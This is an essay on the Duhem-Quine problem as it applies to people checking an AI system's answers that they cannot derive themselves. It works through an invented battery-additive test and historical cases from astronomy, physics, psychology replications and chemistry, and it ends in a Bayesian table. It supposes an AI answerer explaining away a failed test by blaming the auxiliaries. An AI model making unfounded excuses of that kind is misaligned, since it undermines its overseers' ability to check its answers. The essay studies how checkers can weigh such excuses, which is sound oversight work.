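# Auxiliary assumptions that let a failed AI-proposed test be explained away

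## Why does a failed test not by itself show that the answer is wrong?

An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the materials, the instruments and how people carried out the work. When the predicted result does not appear, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be wrong, and the result alone does not show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

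Suppose people ask an AI system a question that they could not have answered themselves. Call the system the answerer, its answer H, and the people the checkers. The checkers may be unable to follow the reasoning behind H, but they can still test it. The answerer derives from H a result O that the checkers should observe if they run a certain experiment or program, or build a certain device. The checkers then do this and look for O. The test fails if the result they observe contradicts O. The checkers would like to conclude that H is wrong, but the answerer can reply that H is right and that something was wrong with the test.

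In an invented example, a company wants longer-lasting battery cells. The answerer claims that adding 2% by weight of a compound, additive X, to the electrolyte (the liquid through which ions travel between the electrodes) increases a cell's cycle life by at least 30%. Cycle life is the number of times a cell can be charged and discharged before its capacity falls to 80% of what it was when new. The company's ordinary cells last 500 cycles, so cells with the additive should last at least 650. The checkers build cells with the additive and put them on a cycling machine, which charges and discharges them and logs their capacity. The logged capacity falls to 80% after 510 cycles.

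Nobody needs to understand why additive X should work in order to see that 510 is less than 650. But the figure of 650 does not follow from H alone. It also needs at least these statements:

- A1: the additive is pure.
- A2: the electrolyte contains almost no water.
- A3: the checkers assembled the cells soundly.
- A4: the temperature stayed steady during the run.
- A5: the cycling machine reads correctly.

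Each of these is an auxiliary assumption, or auxiliary for short, which is a statement we need in addition to the answer to derive the test's predicted result.

### The logic of a failed prediction

If a hypothesis H implied an observation O on its own, a failed test would refute H by modus tollens (if H, then O; not O; therefore not H). Some scientific claims come close to this. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Observing enough positions of a planet that don't all lie on one such ellipse would refute it.

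The battery claim has a different structure:

(H and A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A5) implies O.

Not O.

Therefore not (H and A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A5).

The last line is equivalent to "H is false, or A1 is false, or A2 is false", and so on down the list, and several may be false at once. This is a weak conclusion. Six statements, each true or false, make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the result of 510 cycles excludes only the one in which all six are true. Of the remaining 63, H is false in 32 and true in 31. These counts are not probabilities, and many of the 31 may be far-fetched, but deduction alone excludes none of them. Each further auxiliary roughly doubles their number.

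In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem uses an example from optics to show why a failed test does not by itself refute a hypothesis. The physicist F. E. Neumann had assumed that light in a polarised ray vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° and made to cross the incoming beam should produce alternating dark and light bands. Wiener found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his deduction also relied on a good deal of accepted optics, including the assumption that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that if the average potential energy measures intensity instead, Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with Wiener's result. This was a stronger defence than an unspecified claim of laboratory error because it offered a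 definite alternative that fitted what Wiener saw.

Duhem compared the physicist with a failed theory to a doctor, who must infer where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. A battery laboratory is somewhere between the two. The checkers can draw off some electrolyte and measure its water content separately, but they can test whether the additive prolongs a cell's life only in a complete cell.

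### What the prediction rests on

A careful engineer might write down these five auxiliaries in a few minutes. The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out a more systematic list. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he says that a prediction follows from the theory under test together with auxiliary theories (some of them about instruments), a statement of the experimental conditions, and a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. His companion paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories*, separates theoretical from instrumental auxiliaries and adds the observations themselves, since a defender of the theory can also dispute the record of what happened. Everything here except the theory under test is an auxiliary in the wide sense used above.

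Statements about experimental conditions describe what the checkers did and what they used. One example is the statement that the bottle held pure additive X, and most of the engineer's list is of this kind. The assumption that the cycling machine is accurate is an instrumental auxiliary. A machine that slightly overcharges every cell while displaying the correct voltage could wear out good cells early.

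A theoretical auxiliary is a background scientific claim that the derivation relies on. It is easy to overlook because it often accompanies an assumption about the test conditions. Suppose the checkers measure 15 parts per million of water in the electrolyte. The measurement describes a condition of the test, but the belief that this is too little water to destroy the additive is a theoretical auxiliary, which could be false even if the measurement were perfect.

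The ceteris paribus clause is the assumption that no unlisted factor disturbed the result. For example, vapour from a cleaning solvent in the same room might have got into the cells and reacted with the additive. Once somebody thinks of the vapour, its absence becomes an ordinary auxiliary assumption that the checkers can investigate. Until then, the clause covers it and everything else nobody has thought of, so no single measurement can establish the clause. The clause matters most for claims about causes, such as the claim about additive X. Rubin (2025), in *Popper, Lakatos, & the Replication Crisis*, notes that the philosopher Imre Lakatos conceded that causal theories are not logically refutable. Rubin also criticises the tactic of accepting the clause temporarily so that a test can yield a refutation.

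Meehl gives an example of a test that depends on several doubtful assumptions. A researcher has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The researcher creates stress by falsely telling students that they failed an examination, then measures their need for company by scoring the stories they tell in a psychological test. The experiment assumes that the bad news makes students anxious and that the stories reveal the need. It also assumes that nothing else systematically pushes the scores the other way, though a top student might well disbelieve the grade or be furious about it, and a weak student might not care. Meehl judged the first two assumptions, the auxiliaries, to be arguably as doubtful as the theory.

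Battery checkers are in a much better position than that, since they can measure purity, water, temperature and current. But they share another difficulty that Meehl described. Few derivations are complete, and researchers commonly rely on "obvious" steps that actually need further premises. The battery prediction relies on one such step, since the figure of 650 assumes that the new cells would have lasted 500 cycles without the additive, as the company's earlier cells did. Nothing in A1 to A5 guarantees this. If a poorer batch of electrodes would have given only 390 cycles without the additive, then 510 is a gain of about 31%, and the answer was right.

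### Duhem's claim and Quine's

The name "Duhem-Quine" covers two rather different claims. Duhem restricted his to physics. A physiologist who cuts the front root of a spinal nerve, expecting part of the body to lose movement but keep its feeling, can watch what happens, but a physicist cannot interpret any reading without relying on the theory of the instrument. Duhem added that chemists and physiologists depend on theory in the same way once they use a thermometer or a galvanometer, because they then trust the physics behind it. The battery test falls under this extension because the 80% capacity is not observed directly, but calculated by the cycling machine from current and time.

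Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the claim to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He argued that we test the whole of science against experience at once, and that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with Quine's example of brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who believes the houses are there but sees none can give up the belief, or decide that this is another street, that brick looks different from what they had supposed, or, as a last resort, that the whole experience is a hallucination. Quine did not think these responses were equally sensible. He thought people tend to disturb their existing beliefs as little as they can, and he described the considerations that guide them as pragmatic.

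Gillies finds Quine's version implausible because the group of statements under test is always much smaller than the whole of science. Astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus from Newton's laws needed many further assumptions, but none about bees collecting nectar. This seems right, and it helps anyone checking a test. The battery prediction depends on a long list of statements, most of which somebody could write down, rather than on everything anyone believes. Gillies also thinks Duhem was wrong to draw the boundary between whole sciences. Observation can refute some laws of physics on their own, and there are no doubt hypotheses in chemistry and physiology that it cannot, so whether a hypothesis can be refuted on its own depends on the hypothesis rather than the science it belongs to.

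### Is there always an excuse?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum rejected the suggestion, in Quine's "come what may", that a determined defender can always keep H. If O′ is the result the checkers observed, here 510 cycles, the answerer can keep H and account for O′ only with a revised set of auxiliaries, A′, such that H and A′ together imply O′. Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, pointed out that logic does not guarantee that a non-trivial A′ exists, so someone has to show in each case that one does. He went on to argue that the claim that one always exists is false in the testing of physical geometry.

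The restriction to non-trivial revisions matters because trivial ones are always available. Laudan (1965) explains in *Grünbaum on "The Duhemian Argument"* that Grünbaum readily granted that one could take O′ itself as the new auxiliary. For example, H together with "the cells lasted 510 cycles" implies that the cells lasted 510 cycles. A non-trivial revision would be that the electrolyte held 300 parts per million of water and that this much water destroys most of the additive early in the run. Chemists would have to work out whether that, together with H, leads to about 510 cycles and not to 300, and it might not.

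The objection is sound, but it leaves Duhem's claim intact. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, distinguishes the claim that a failed prediction cannot refute a single hypothesis in isolation from the claim that one can always save a chosen hypothesis by adjusting others. Grünbaum's argument applies to the second claim, which Duhem never made. On Laudan's reading, Duhem accepted that a physicist might search for such an adjustment and find none. The physicist should then abandon the theory as a whole, without declaring every hypothesis in it false. In a letter to Grünbaum that Ariew quotes, Quine later conceded that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial".

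The answerer needs a worked-out A′ to explain the 510 cycles, but it can avoid contradicting them just by saying that some auxiliary was false. For example, "The additive works, but the electrolyte was too wet" is consistent with 510 cycles, but it is equally consistent with 400 or 600, so it doesn't explain the result. The test still hasn't refuted the answer, which leaves the checkers with a problem.

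None of this makes the excuse a good one. In a later essay, *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan objects to arguments that treat whatever is logically possible as reasonable. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) explain in *Duhem's problem revisited* that the hypothesis and its auxiliaries have equal standing in the bare deduction, so logic alone cannot distribute the blame between them. Further information about any one of them, such as a reading of the water content, changes the problem and can justify suspecting it more than the rest. The deduction does not settle when such information makes it right to blame an auxiliary, or how far a failure should lower confidence in H.

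### Severity

Even if nobody would excuse a failure, a test can also be poor because a false answer would probably pass it. The severity of a test is the probability that it would have failed if the answer were false. Meehl has a similar requirement, which he calls theoretical risk, that the predicted observation should be improbable without the theory. Suppose the answerer had predicted only that cells with additive X would last more than 400 cycles. Ordinary cells last 500, so cells with a useless additive would pass, and the test's severity is close to zero.

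The threshold of 650 cycles makes the test far more severe. If only 2 in 100 ordinary cells reach 650 cycles, a test on a single cell has a severity of 0.98 against the possibility that the additive does nothing. The severity is lower against the possibility that the additive adds 25%, which would also make the answer false. Those cells would last 625 cycles on average, and a fair number would get past 650.

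Passing a low-severity test is almost no evidence for an answer, because a false answer would have passed too. Excusable failure is a different defect, and even a test of maximum severity can have it. If a fault in the cycling machine ends every run at 300 cycles, the test is certain to fail when the answer is false, so its severity is 1. But the test is also certain to fail when the answer is true, so an answerer is right to blame the machine.

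A bolder prediction therefore does not make a failure harder to explain away. If the answerer had predicted a gain of 60%, the threshold would have been 800 cycles and a false answer would have been even less likely to pass, but the purity of the additive, the water in the electrolyte and the state of the machine would have been just as uncertain. For a failure to count against H, the checkers need reasons, independent of the test's outcome, to trust the auxiliaries. If they could not have found the answer themselves, the answerer may well know more about those auxiliaries than they do.

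## When is it right to blame the test instead of the answer?

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury were not moving as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In both cases the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed the auxiliary assumption that astronomers already knew of every body whose pull mattered. He reasoned in much the same way each time, but he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

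### Neptune and Vulcan

For decades, Uranus had strayed from the orbit astronomers predicted. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) recounts that Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel suggested in the 1820s that the theory might be wrong, with gravity departing from Newton's inverse-square law and varying from one body to another. Experiments contradicted this, and astronomers had abandoned the idea by the 1840s. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams instead independently assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where it would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had given and found Neptune within a degree of it.

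Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, describe how Le Verrier calculated in 1859 that the other planets should turn it by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The observed figure was 38 arcseconds higher, and later astronomers put the excess at 43. He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. He saw at once that a single planet in a suitable orbit would need about the mass of Mercury and would outshine it, so astronomers should already have noticed it during eclipses or as it crossed the Sun. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

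Then a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote that he had seen a small dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier travelled to question him, was convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier admitted that the object was too light to explain Mercury's motion but kept believing in it.

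Observers looked for Vulcan during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 and did not find it. During the 1878 eclipse, James Craig Watson saw two reddish objects near the Sun and ran to ask Simon Newcomb, at a nearby telescope, to measure one of them. Newcomb was busy measuring another object, later found to be an ordinary star, and the eclipse ended before Watson got back to his own telescope. Le Verrier had died the year before, still believing that Vulcan existed. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's excess precession without a new planet, so in this case the fault lay with Newton's theory.

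### A contraction that hid the evidence

Physicists of the late nineteenth century thought light travelled through the ether, a medium that filled all space. If the Earth moves through the ether, the speed of light measured on Earth should depend on its direction. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference but did not find it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether idea by proposing that objects shrink along their direction of motion through the ether. For the Earth's speed around the Sun, the shrinkage is about 5 parts in a billion, exactly enough to hide the effect.

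This looks like an ad hoc rescue, a change to an auxiliary assumption made only to save the answer, with no independent support and no new prediction. The philosopher Karl Popper thought it was one, complaining in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that the contraction had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment.

Grünbaum showed in 1959 that the contraction hypothesis did make a new prediction, contrary to what Popper had claimed. Popper admitted the mistake in a later footnote but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity. As Schindler explains in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, the contraction cancels the effect of turning the apparatus, but not the effect of changing its speed. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for an effect of speed and found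 none, which refuted the hypothesis in its original form.

So an excuse can be testable and still be artificial, as Lorentz half conceded about this one. Many philosophers therefore ask for independent support, meaning evidence for the excuse besides the failure it explains. Schindler thinks this requirement is also wrong. He sees no sign that astronomers thought the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc even before Galle found the planet, when it had no independent support. On his account, an excuse is ad hoc when neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives any reason to believe it. Newton's mechanics gave a reason to expect another planet near Uranus. Lorentz had to assume that molecular forces follow the same laws as electrical forces, and he wrote that there was no reason to assume this.

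### "The electrolyte was damp"

Suppose that the answerer responds to the 510 cycles by saying only that the electrolyte was damp.

Popper's rule was that a new auxiliary is acceptable only if it makes the whole system of claims more testable. The bare excuse fails because it removes one prediction and adds none. Popper made an exception for certain statements about single occasions, which he called harmless, such as the suggestion that a measurement nobody can repeat was an error. The damp electrolyte doesn't qualify, even though it concerns one bottle on one day, because the checkers can repeat a battery test. For repeatable experiments, Popper held that scientists should accept the result or reject it in the light of a counter-experiment. An answerer that wants the checkers to set the 510 cycles aside should therefore propose another run and predict its result.

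An explanation that blames water in the electrolyte has to specify what the water did. Perhaps it destroyed the additive but left the cells otherwise unharmed. Then cells with the same damp electrolyte and no additive should also last about 500 cycles, and cells with the additive in dry electrolyte should reach 650. Or perhaps the additive worked, but the water was also wearing out the cells. Then damp cells without the additive should last only about 390 cycles, because 390 plus 30% is 507. The checkers can distinguish these explanations by cycling a few damp cells without the additive. Both explanations also imply that any electrolyte left in the bottle contains too much water, which a chemist can measure the same day.

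Schindler's question about background knowledge has a different answer for each story. Chemists know that water reacts with the salt used in most lithium-ion electrolytes to form an acid that attacks the cell, so they have reason to believe that damp wears cells out. Whether damp also destroys additive X depends on the additive's chemistry, and the answerer may be the only source for that.

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos required more than testability and judged a theory by the series of changes its defenders make to it. The series is progressive if each new version predicts more than the one before and some of the extra predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Here, the excuse passes if the leftover electrolyte contains 300 parts per million of water and the dry cells last 655 cycles. It fails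 if the leftover electrolyte turns out to be dry, whether or not the claim about the additive is true.

The weakness of this standard is that it sets no deadline. Lakatos, who rejected settling such disputes by deciding to treat the auxiliaries as true, imagined a planet that strays from its Newtonian path. An astronomer blames a small unseen planet. When telescopes do not find it, he blames a cloud of cosmic dust for hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos considered this perfectly rational, provided that each step adds something testable and there is an occasional success. A company cannot wait that long. At two cycles a day, a cell takes 325 days to reach 650 cycles, so three excuses with a new run for each would take more than two and a half years.

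Lakatos also held that scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have a better one. This is consistent with how astronomers treated Mercury's odd motion: they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a replacement. The rule gives much less protection to the claim that additive X works, because an alternative was available from the start. The hypothesis that the additive does nothing predicts about 500 cycles, so it can account for 510 without extra assumptions.

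Meehl wrote in *Appraising and Amending Theories* that amending auxiliaries to defend a theory is worth the trouble only if the theory has "money in the bank", which it earns when its risky predictions come true. The chemistry behind additive X would have earned some if, for instance, it had correctly predicted that one related compound would lengthen cycle life by 18% and another would shorten it by 10%. Correct answers from the same AI system about bridges or proteins are evidence that the system is reliable, but they don't count under Meehl's principle because they are not successes of this theory.

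Meehl also warned that a defender who brings in a new factor to explain one failure must explain why that factor didn't affect the other results. He compared failing to do this to gerrymandering. If the answerer had earlier cited a pilot cell that lasted 660 cycles, and the checkers had filled that cell from the same bottle, the answerer could not then claim that the bottle was too damp for the additive to work.

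Duhem offered no rule. He thought that scientists rely on "good sense", and there is some truth in this. An experienced battery engineer will take damp seriously as an explanation if the checkers filled the cells on an open bench in August, but will find it much less likely if they worked in a sealed box of dry argon. But people can't write good sense down in advance or check whether somebody has it. Le Verrier had as much experience of planetary orbits as anybody alive, and he still wrongly predicted the planet Vulcan.

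None of these standards would have separated Neptune from Vulcan before anyone had looked for them. Both hypotheses were testable, made new predictions, and were proposed to save a theory with an extraordinary record, which by 1859 included the discovery of Neptune. The best warning available about Vulcan came from Le Verrier himself, who pointed out that astronomers should already have seen a planet so bright. It therefore seems best to use the standards to decide which excuses deserve a test, and to rely on the test to find out whether an excuse is true.

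### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of physicists with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced a result that contradicted special relativity. Neutrinos sent 730 kilometres to the detector from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake before the announcement and had not found one.

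Most physicists suspected the test, with good reason. In 1987 astronomers had seen a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and its neutrinos had reached the Earth only a few hours before its light. OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by about one part in 40,000. At that speed the star's neutrinos would have arrived about four years early. The comparison did not settle the matter, because the star's neutrinos had much lower energies and a neutrino's speed might depend on its energy. No one could yet say which part of the test was at fault, either.

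The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of particles, which made it easier to tell when each neutrino had set out. Twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out one suspected source of error, how the physicists had analysed the long pulses. It could not reveal a fault in the clocks and cables, because the team used the same ones.

An optical fibre carrying the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock turned out not to be fully plugged in. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early. The clock's oscillator was also running slightly fast, which reduced the error by about 15 nanoseconds. Together the two faults account for almost the whole anomaly.

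The physicists then tested this explanation against data unrelated to CERN. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, which had its own timing system. If the bad connection was to blame, OPERA's times for these particles should have shifted relative to LVD's for as long as the connection was bad. They did shift, by about 73 nanoseconds, from 2008 until December 2011, when the team repaired the connection. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos' lead over light fell to 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In May 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso timed new pulses from CERN, and all four found speeds consistent with that of light.

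This is about as good as a case for blaming the test can get. The explanation gave the error a size, a direction and two dates, and the cosmic-ray records could have contradicted all three. For the battery, the equivalent would be a measurement of the water in the leftover electrolyte, plus a damp cell and a dry cell that both behaved as the excuse implied. It would also have been true to say in September 2011 that something was wrong with the timing, but at that point it was only a well-founded suspicion.

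### Failed replications in psychology

The OPERA physicists had one apparatus to search, but psychologists have argued for years about a much vaguer excuse, the hidden moderator. This is an unrecognised difference between the original study and the repetition, perhaps in the participants or the setting, that weakens or removes the effect. *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) cites the project that began the argument, in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and rated only 39% of the effects as replicated. Hidden moderators are one explanation for that result, and another is that many of the original findings were false positives.

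Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in 2016 that poor copies of the original procedures had caused many of the failures. The replicators had asked the original researchers beforehand whether they endorsed the replication plan. About 60% of the replications with an endorsed plan succeeded, compared with about 15% of the others. This difference suggests that poor copying played a part, but researchers may also have been slower to endorse a test of an effect they privately thought was fragile.

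If bad procedures caused the replications to fail, better procedures should produce the original effects. A large team led by Charles Ebersole tested this in Many Labs 5, published in 2020. From the 100 replications, the team chose ten whose designs the original researchers had raised concerns about before data collection. Only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant effect. The team revised the procedures and put them through formal expert review. It then ran the old and revised procedures at the same time, typically in six or seven laboratories and with about 1,280 participants for each finding, so that a difference between their results would show the effect of the revision.

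The revised procedures made almost no difference. The team expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old procedures and 0.05 with the revised ones. When the team pooled all the evidence on each finding, including the original study, the median was 0.07.

One of the ten findings concerned "tempting fate". In the original study, people thought bad luck was more likely for someone who had invited it. For example, they thought a student was more likely to be called on in class if the student hadn't done the reading. The effect was stronger when participants had a second task to distract them. An online replication had found neither result, but the original researchers had warned beforehand that the second task might work less well online and that people recruited there might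 respond differently to the scenario. For Many Labs 5, Maya Mathur and colleagues designed a new procedure with the original researchers and ran it with 754 participants at four universities chosen for their similarity to the original one. Neither result appeared, and the findings were much the same at six less similar universities and in a new online sample. The team added that, statistically, the original results were not flatly inconsistent with theirs.

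Many Labs 2, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2018, also looked for hidden moderators, by repeating 28 findings in many settings. If an effect is real but depends on the setting, it should be strong in some places and weak or absent in others. The project had 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and each sample took part in about half of the studies. Fifteen of the findings replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance. The median effect size, measured as the difference between group averages in standard deviations, fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

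Eleven of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain, so settings do sometimes matter. But most of these were among the largest effects, which had replicated well. Only one of the effects that were near zero overall varied significantly. The others were close to zero nearly everywhere, which is evidence against the idea that the replicators had simply picked the wrong places.

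Defenders of hidden moderators have some evidence on their side. In 2016, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues asked raters how much the topic of each of the 100 original studies was likely to depend on context such as time, culture or location, and found that the more context-dependent topics had replicated less often. Yoel Inbar answered that social psychology scores higher on context and replicates less often than cognitive psychology, and that the link largely disappears after accounting for this difference between the fields. Many Labs 2, however, could detect only moderators that differed between its own samples. If something had changed everywhere since the original studies, the effect would have been missing from every sample.

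Rubin defends the hidden-moderator explanation on more philosophical grounds. He notes that critics have called it unrealistic, lacking in evidence and a "cop-out", and that some fear it could be used against any direct replication. He argues that researchers who follow Lakatos need not be embarrassed by it. They can ask what differed between the two studies, turn the suspected difference into a new falsifiable hypothesis, and test that. His example is the claim that being a swan causes whiteness. After seeing black swans, a defender can add that Australia is an exception, then test the revised claim by looking at more swans.

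Good excuses do work this way, but that doesn't help the ones researchers have tested. In Many Labs 5, experts named what they thought was wrong with the replications, the team changed it, and most of the effects still did not appear. The ten studies were not a random sample, and no review can anticipate every difference that might matter, so a hidden moderator could still explain any one failure. But "the replicators did it wrong" is now a much weaker general explanation. If an answerer blames the checkers' technique, and they correct it and get 510 cycles again, its excuse is weakened in the same way.

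### Two kinds of error

People and AI systems can make two mistakes when deciding whether to blame the test or the answer. They can keep a false answer by blaming a sound test, as Le Verrier did when he kept Newton's account of Mercury and searched for a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. They can also reject a true answer because it failed a faulty test.

The best example of dropping a true answer is a case from chemistry that Lakatos describes at length. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. He knew that many measurements disagreed and blamed impure samples. His followers spent decades devising better methods of purification, but chlorine's measured weight stayed at about 35.5. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, whose measurements were among the most careful, concluded that Prout's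 idea had no foundation. Jean Marignac replied that he trusted Stas's experiments, but that imperfect methods might still explain the differences from Prout's values.

Marignac's reply was a weak excuse in 1860. William Crookes later made it more specific by proposing theories of how to separate the supposed mixtures, but these theories were false. Yet the samples were impure in a sense that none of these chemists had in mind. Chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, about three quarters with a weight close to 35 and one quarter close to 37, which gives an average of 35.5. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so no chemical purification of the time could have separated them. The faulty auxiliary assumption was that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements, and Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists gave it up only after 1910. The weights of single kinds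 of atom are very nearly whole numbers, so Prout was a good deal closer to the truth than Stas allowed, though not exactly right.

Crookes's failure matters for the battery too. If the leftover electrolyte proves dry, the answerer can no longer blame moisture, but a fault nobody has thought of may still have ruined the test.

A rule that keeps checkers from rejecting true answers tends to make them accept false ones, and vice versa. Suppose one battery test in five has a fault that makes it fail whatever the additive does. Checkers who never blame the test will reject a fifth of the true answers they test, but if they always blame it, they won't reject any false answers. It is better to blame the test only when somebody has found the fault, as the physicists at Gran Sasso did. This works only for faults that leave a trace, so it can't help if, for example, the electrolyte may have been damp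 but the checkers poured away what was left before anyone measured it.

The two mistakes also differ in cost. A company that keeps a false answer pays for more 325-day runs but will probably discover the mistake eventually. If it drops a true answer, it loses a battery that lasts 30% longer and may never find out, because people seldom return to ideas they have abandoned. This is a reason to accept the first excuse more readily, at least when a new run is cheap compared with what the additive would be worth.

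Often the checkers won't be able to confirm an excuse or rule it out. Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that no sharp line separates legitimate excuses from ad hoc ones. In his view, good excuses differ from bad ones only in how probable they were beforehand and how well they fit the awkward result, and people call an excuse ad hoc when it was improbable but fits very well. If he is right, the checkers should ask how likely it was, before the test failed, that the electrolyte was damp, and how likely 510 cycles would be if it was.

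## How far should a failed test lower confidence in the answer?

The checkers can calculate how much a failed test should lower their confidence in the answer if they can put one number on how confident they were beforehand that the answer was right and another on how confident they were that the test was sound.

Let H be the claim that additive X lengthens cycle life by at least 30%, and P(H) its probability before the run. Let A be the claim that all the auxiliaries are true, and P(A|H) its probability given H. Whether the electrolyte is dry rarely has anything to do with whether the additive works, so P(A|H) is usually close to P(A). The two can differ if the answerer also wrote the procedure, since a reliable answerer is more likely to get both the answer and the procedure right.

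### Strevens's formula

A failed test shows that H and A are not both true. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how far P(H) should fall if the checkers learn nothing else from the failure, and Gershman later used the result to explain why people's beliefs are so hard to shift. It follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new information:

P(H | not (H and A)) = P(not (H and A) | H) × P(H) / P(not (H and A))

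If H is true, "H and A" can be false only because A is false, so the first term on the right is 1 − P(A|H). The denominator is 1 minus the probability of "H and A", which is P(A|H) × P(H). Therefore:

new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A|H)) / (1 − P(A|H) × P(H))

How far a failed test should lower confidence in the answer depends on how much the checkers trusted the test. Suppose they were 70% confident in the additive and 60% confident in the test. The failure lowers their confidence in the additive to 0.7 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.42), or about 48%. If they had been 95% confident in the test, their confidence in the additive would fall to about 10%, and at 99% it would fall to about 2%.

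The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. A failure multiplies the odds of H by 1 − P(A|H), which is the probability, if H is true, that something was wrong with the test. Odds of 7 to 3 are about 2.33, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.93, which is again a probability of 0.48.

This form makes the effect of repeated tests easy to calculate. If the checkers run three tests, each with a 40% chance of a fault, and all three fail, the probability of H drops from 0.70 to 0.48, then 0.27, then 0.13, provided the faults are independent. Three runs with electrolyte from the same damp bottle are not much better than one, just as OPERA's second measurement could not expose a bad cable that both measurements relied on.

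### Many small doubts

A 60% probability for A can be realistic even for a competent laboratory, because A is a conjunction and its probability shrinks with every statement added to it. If the prediction depends on ten independent auxiliaries and the checkers are 95% confident in each, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The failure then leaves the probability of H at about 0.48, even though nobody seriously doubted any single assumption. If the checkers can raise their confidence in each auxiliary to 99.5%, the probability of A rises to about 0.95 and the failure lowers the probability of H to about 0.10.

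A failed test can also make it likely that some auxiliary is false while each one remains likely to be true. With ten auxiliaries, each 95% likely to be true before the test, the probability that at least one is false rises to about 0.69 after the failure, but each is still about 91% likely to be true. An answerer could fairly reply that something was probably wrong with the test, yet have no particular fault to suggest.

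To lower the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.05 after one failure, the checkers would need to be almost 98% confident in the whole test, which means about 99.8% confident in each of ten independent auxiliaries. They could be less confident in each one if the auxiliaries tend to be true or false together. A laboratory that dries its electrolyte properly probably also seals its cells properly, so the probability that everything was in order is higher than the product of the individual probabilities. It can never be higher than the probability of the weakest auxiliary, though, so a single poorly supported assumption can prevent a failure from greatly lowering confidence in the answer.

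### What the number of cycles adds

Strevens's formula assumes that the result affects H only by refuting "H and A". This requires the observed result to be equally probable if H is true and the test was faulty, or if H is false. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. Strevens defended his treatment in a published reply. He had designed it to isolate the part of a failure's effect that comes from refuting the combination. Gershman, who uses the formula, thinks exceptions to the assumption are probably rare.

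The battery test suggests that they may be fairly common. The assumption is nearly true if the checkers know only that a cell fell short of 650 cycles, because a useless additive and a spoilt test would both almost always lead to that result. But the checkers also know that the cell lasted 510 cycles, which is close to what an ordinary cell would do.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the additive either works as claimed or does nothing, and that the test has a 60% chance of being sound. A faulty test is equally likely to end a run at any point up to 650 cycles, so the run has about a 3% chance of ending in any given 20-cycle stretch. In a sound test of an additive that does nothing, about 10% of runs end within 10 cycles of 510, and almost none end near 80.

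| Case | Probability before the run | Chance of about 510 cycles | Chance of about 80 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive works, test sound | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive works, test faulty | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Additive useless, test sound | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Additive useless, test faulty | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

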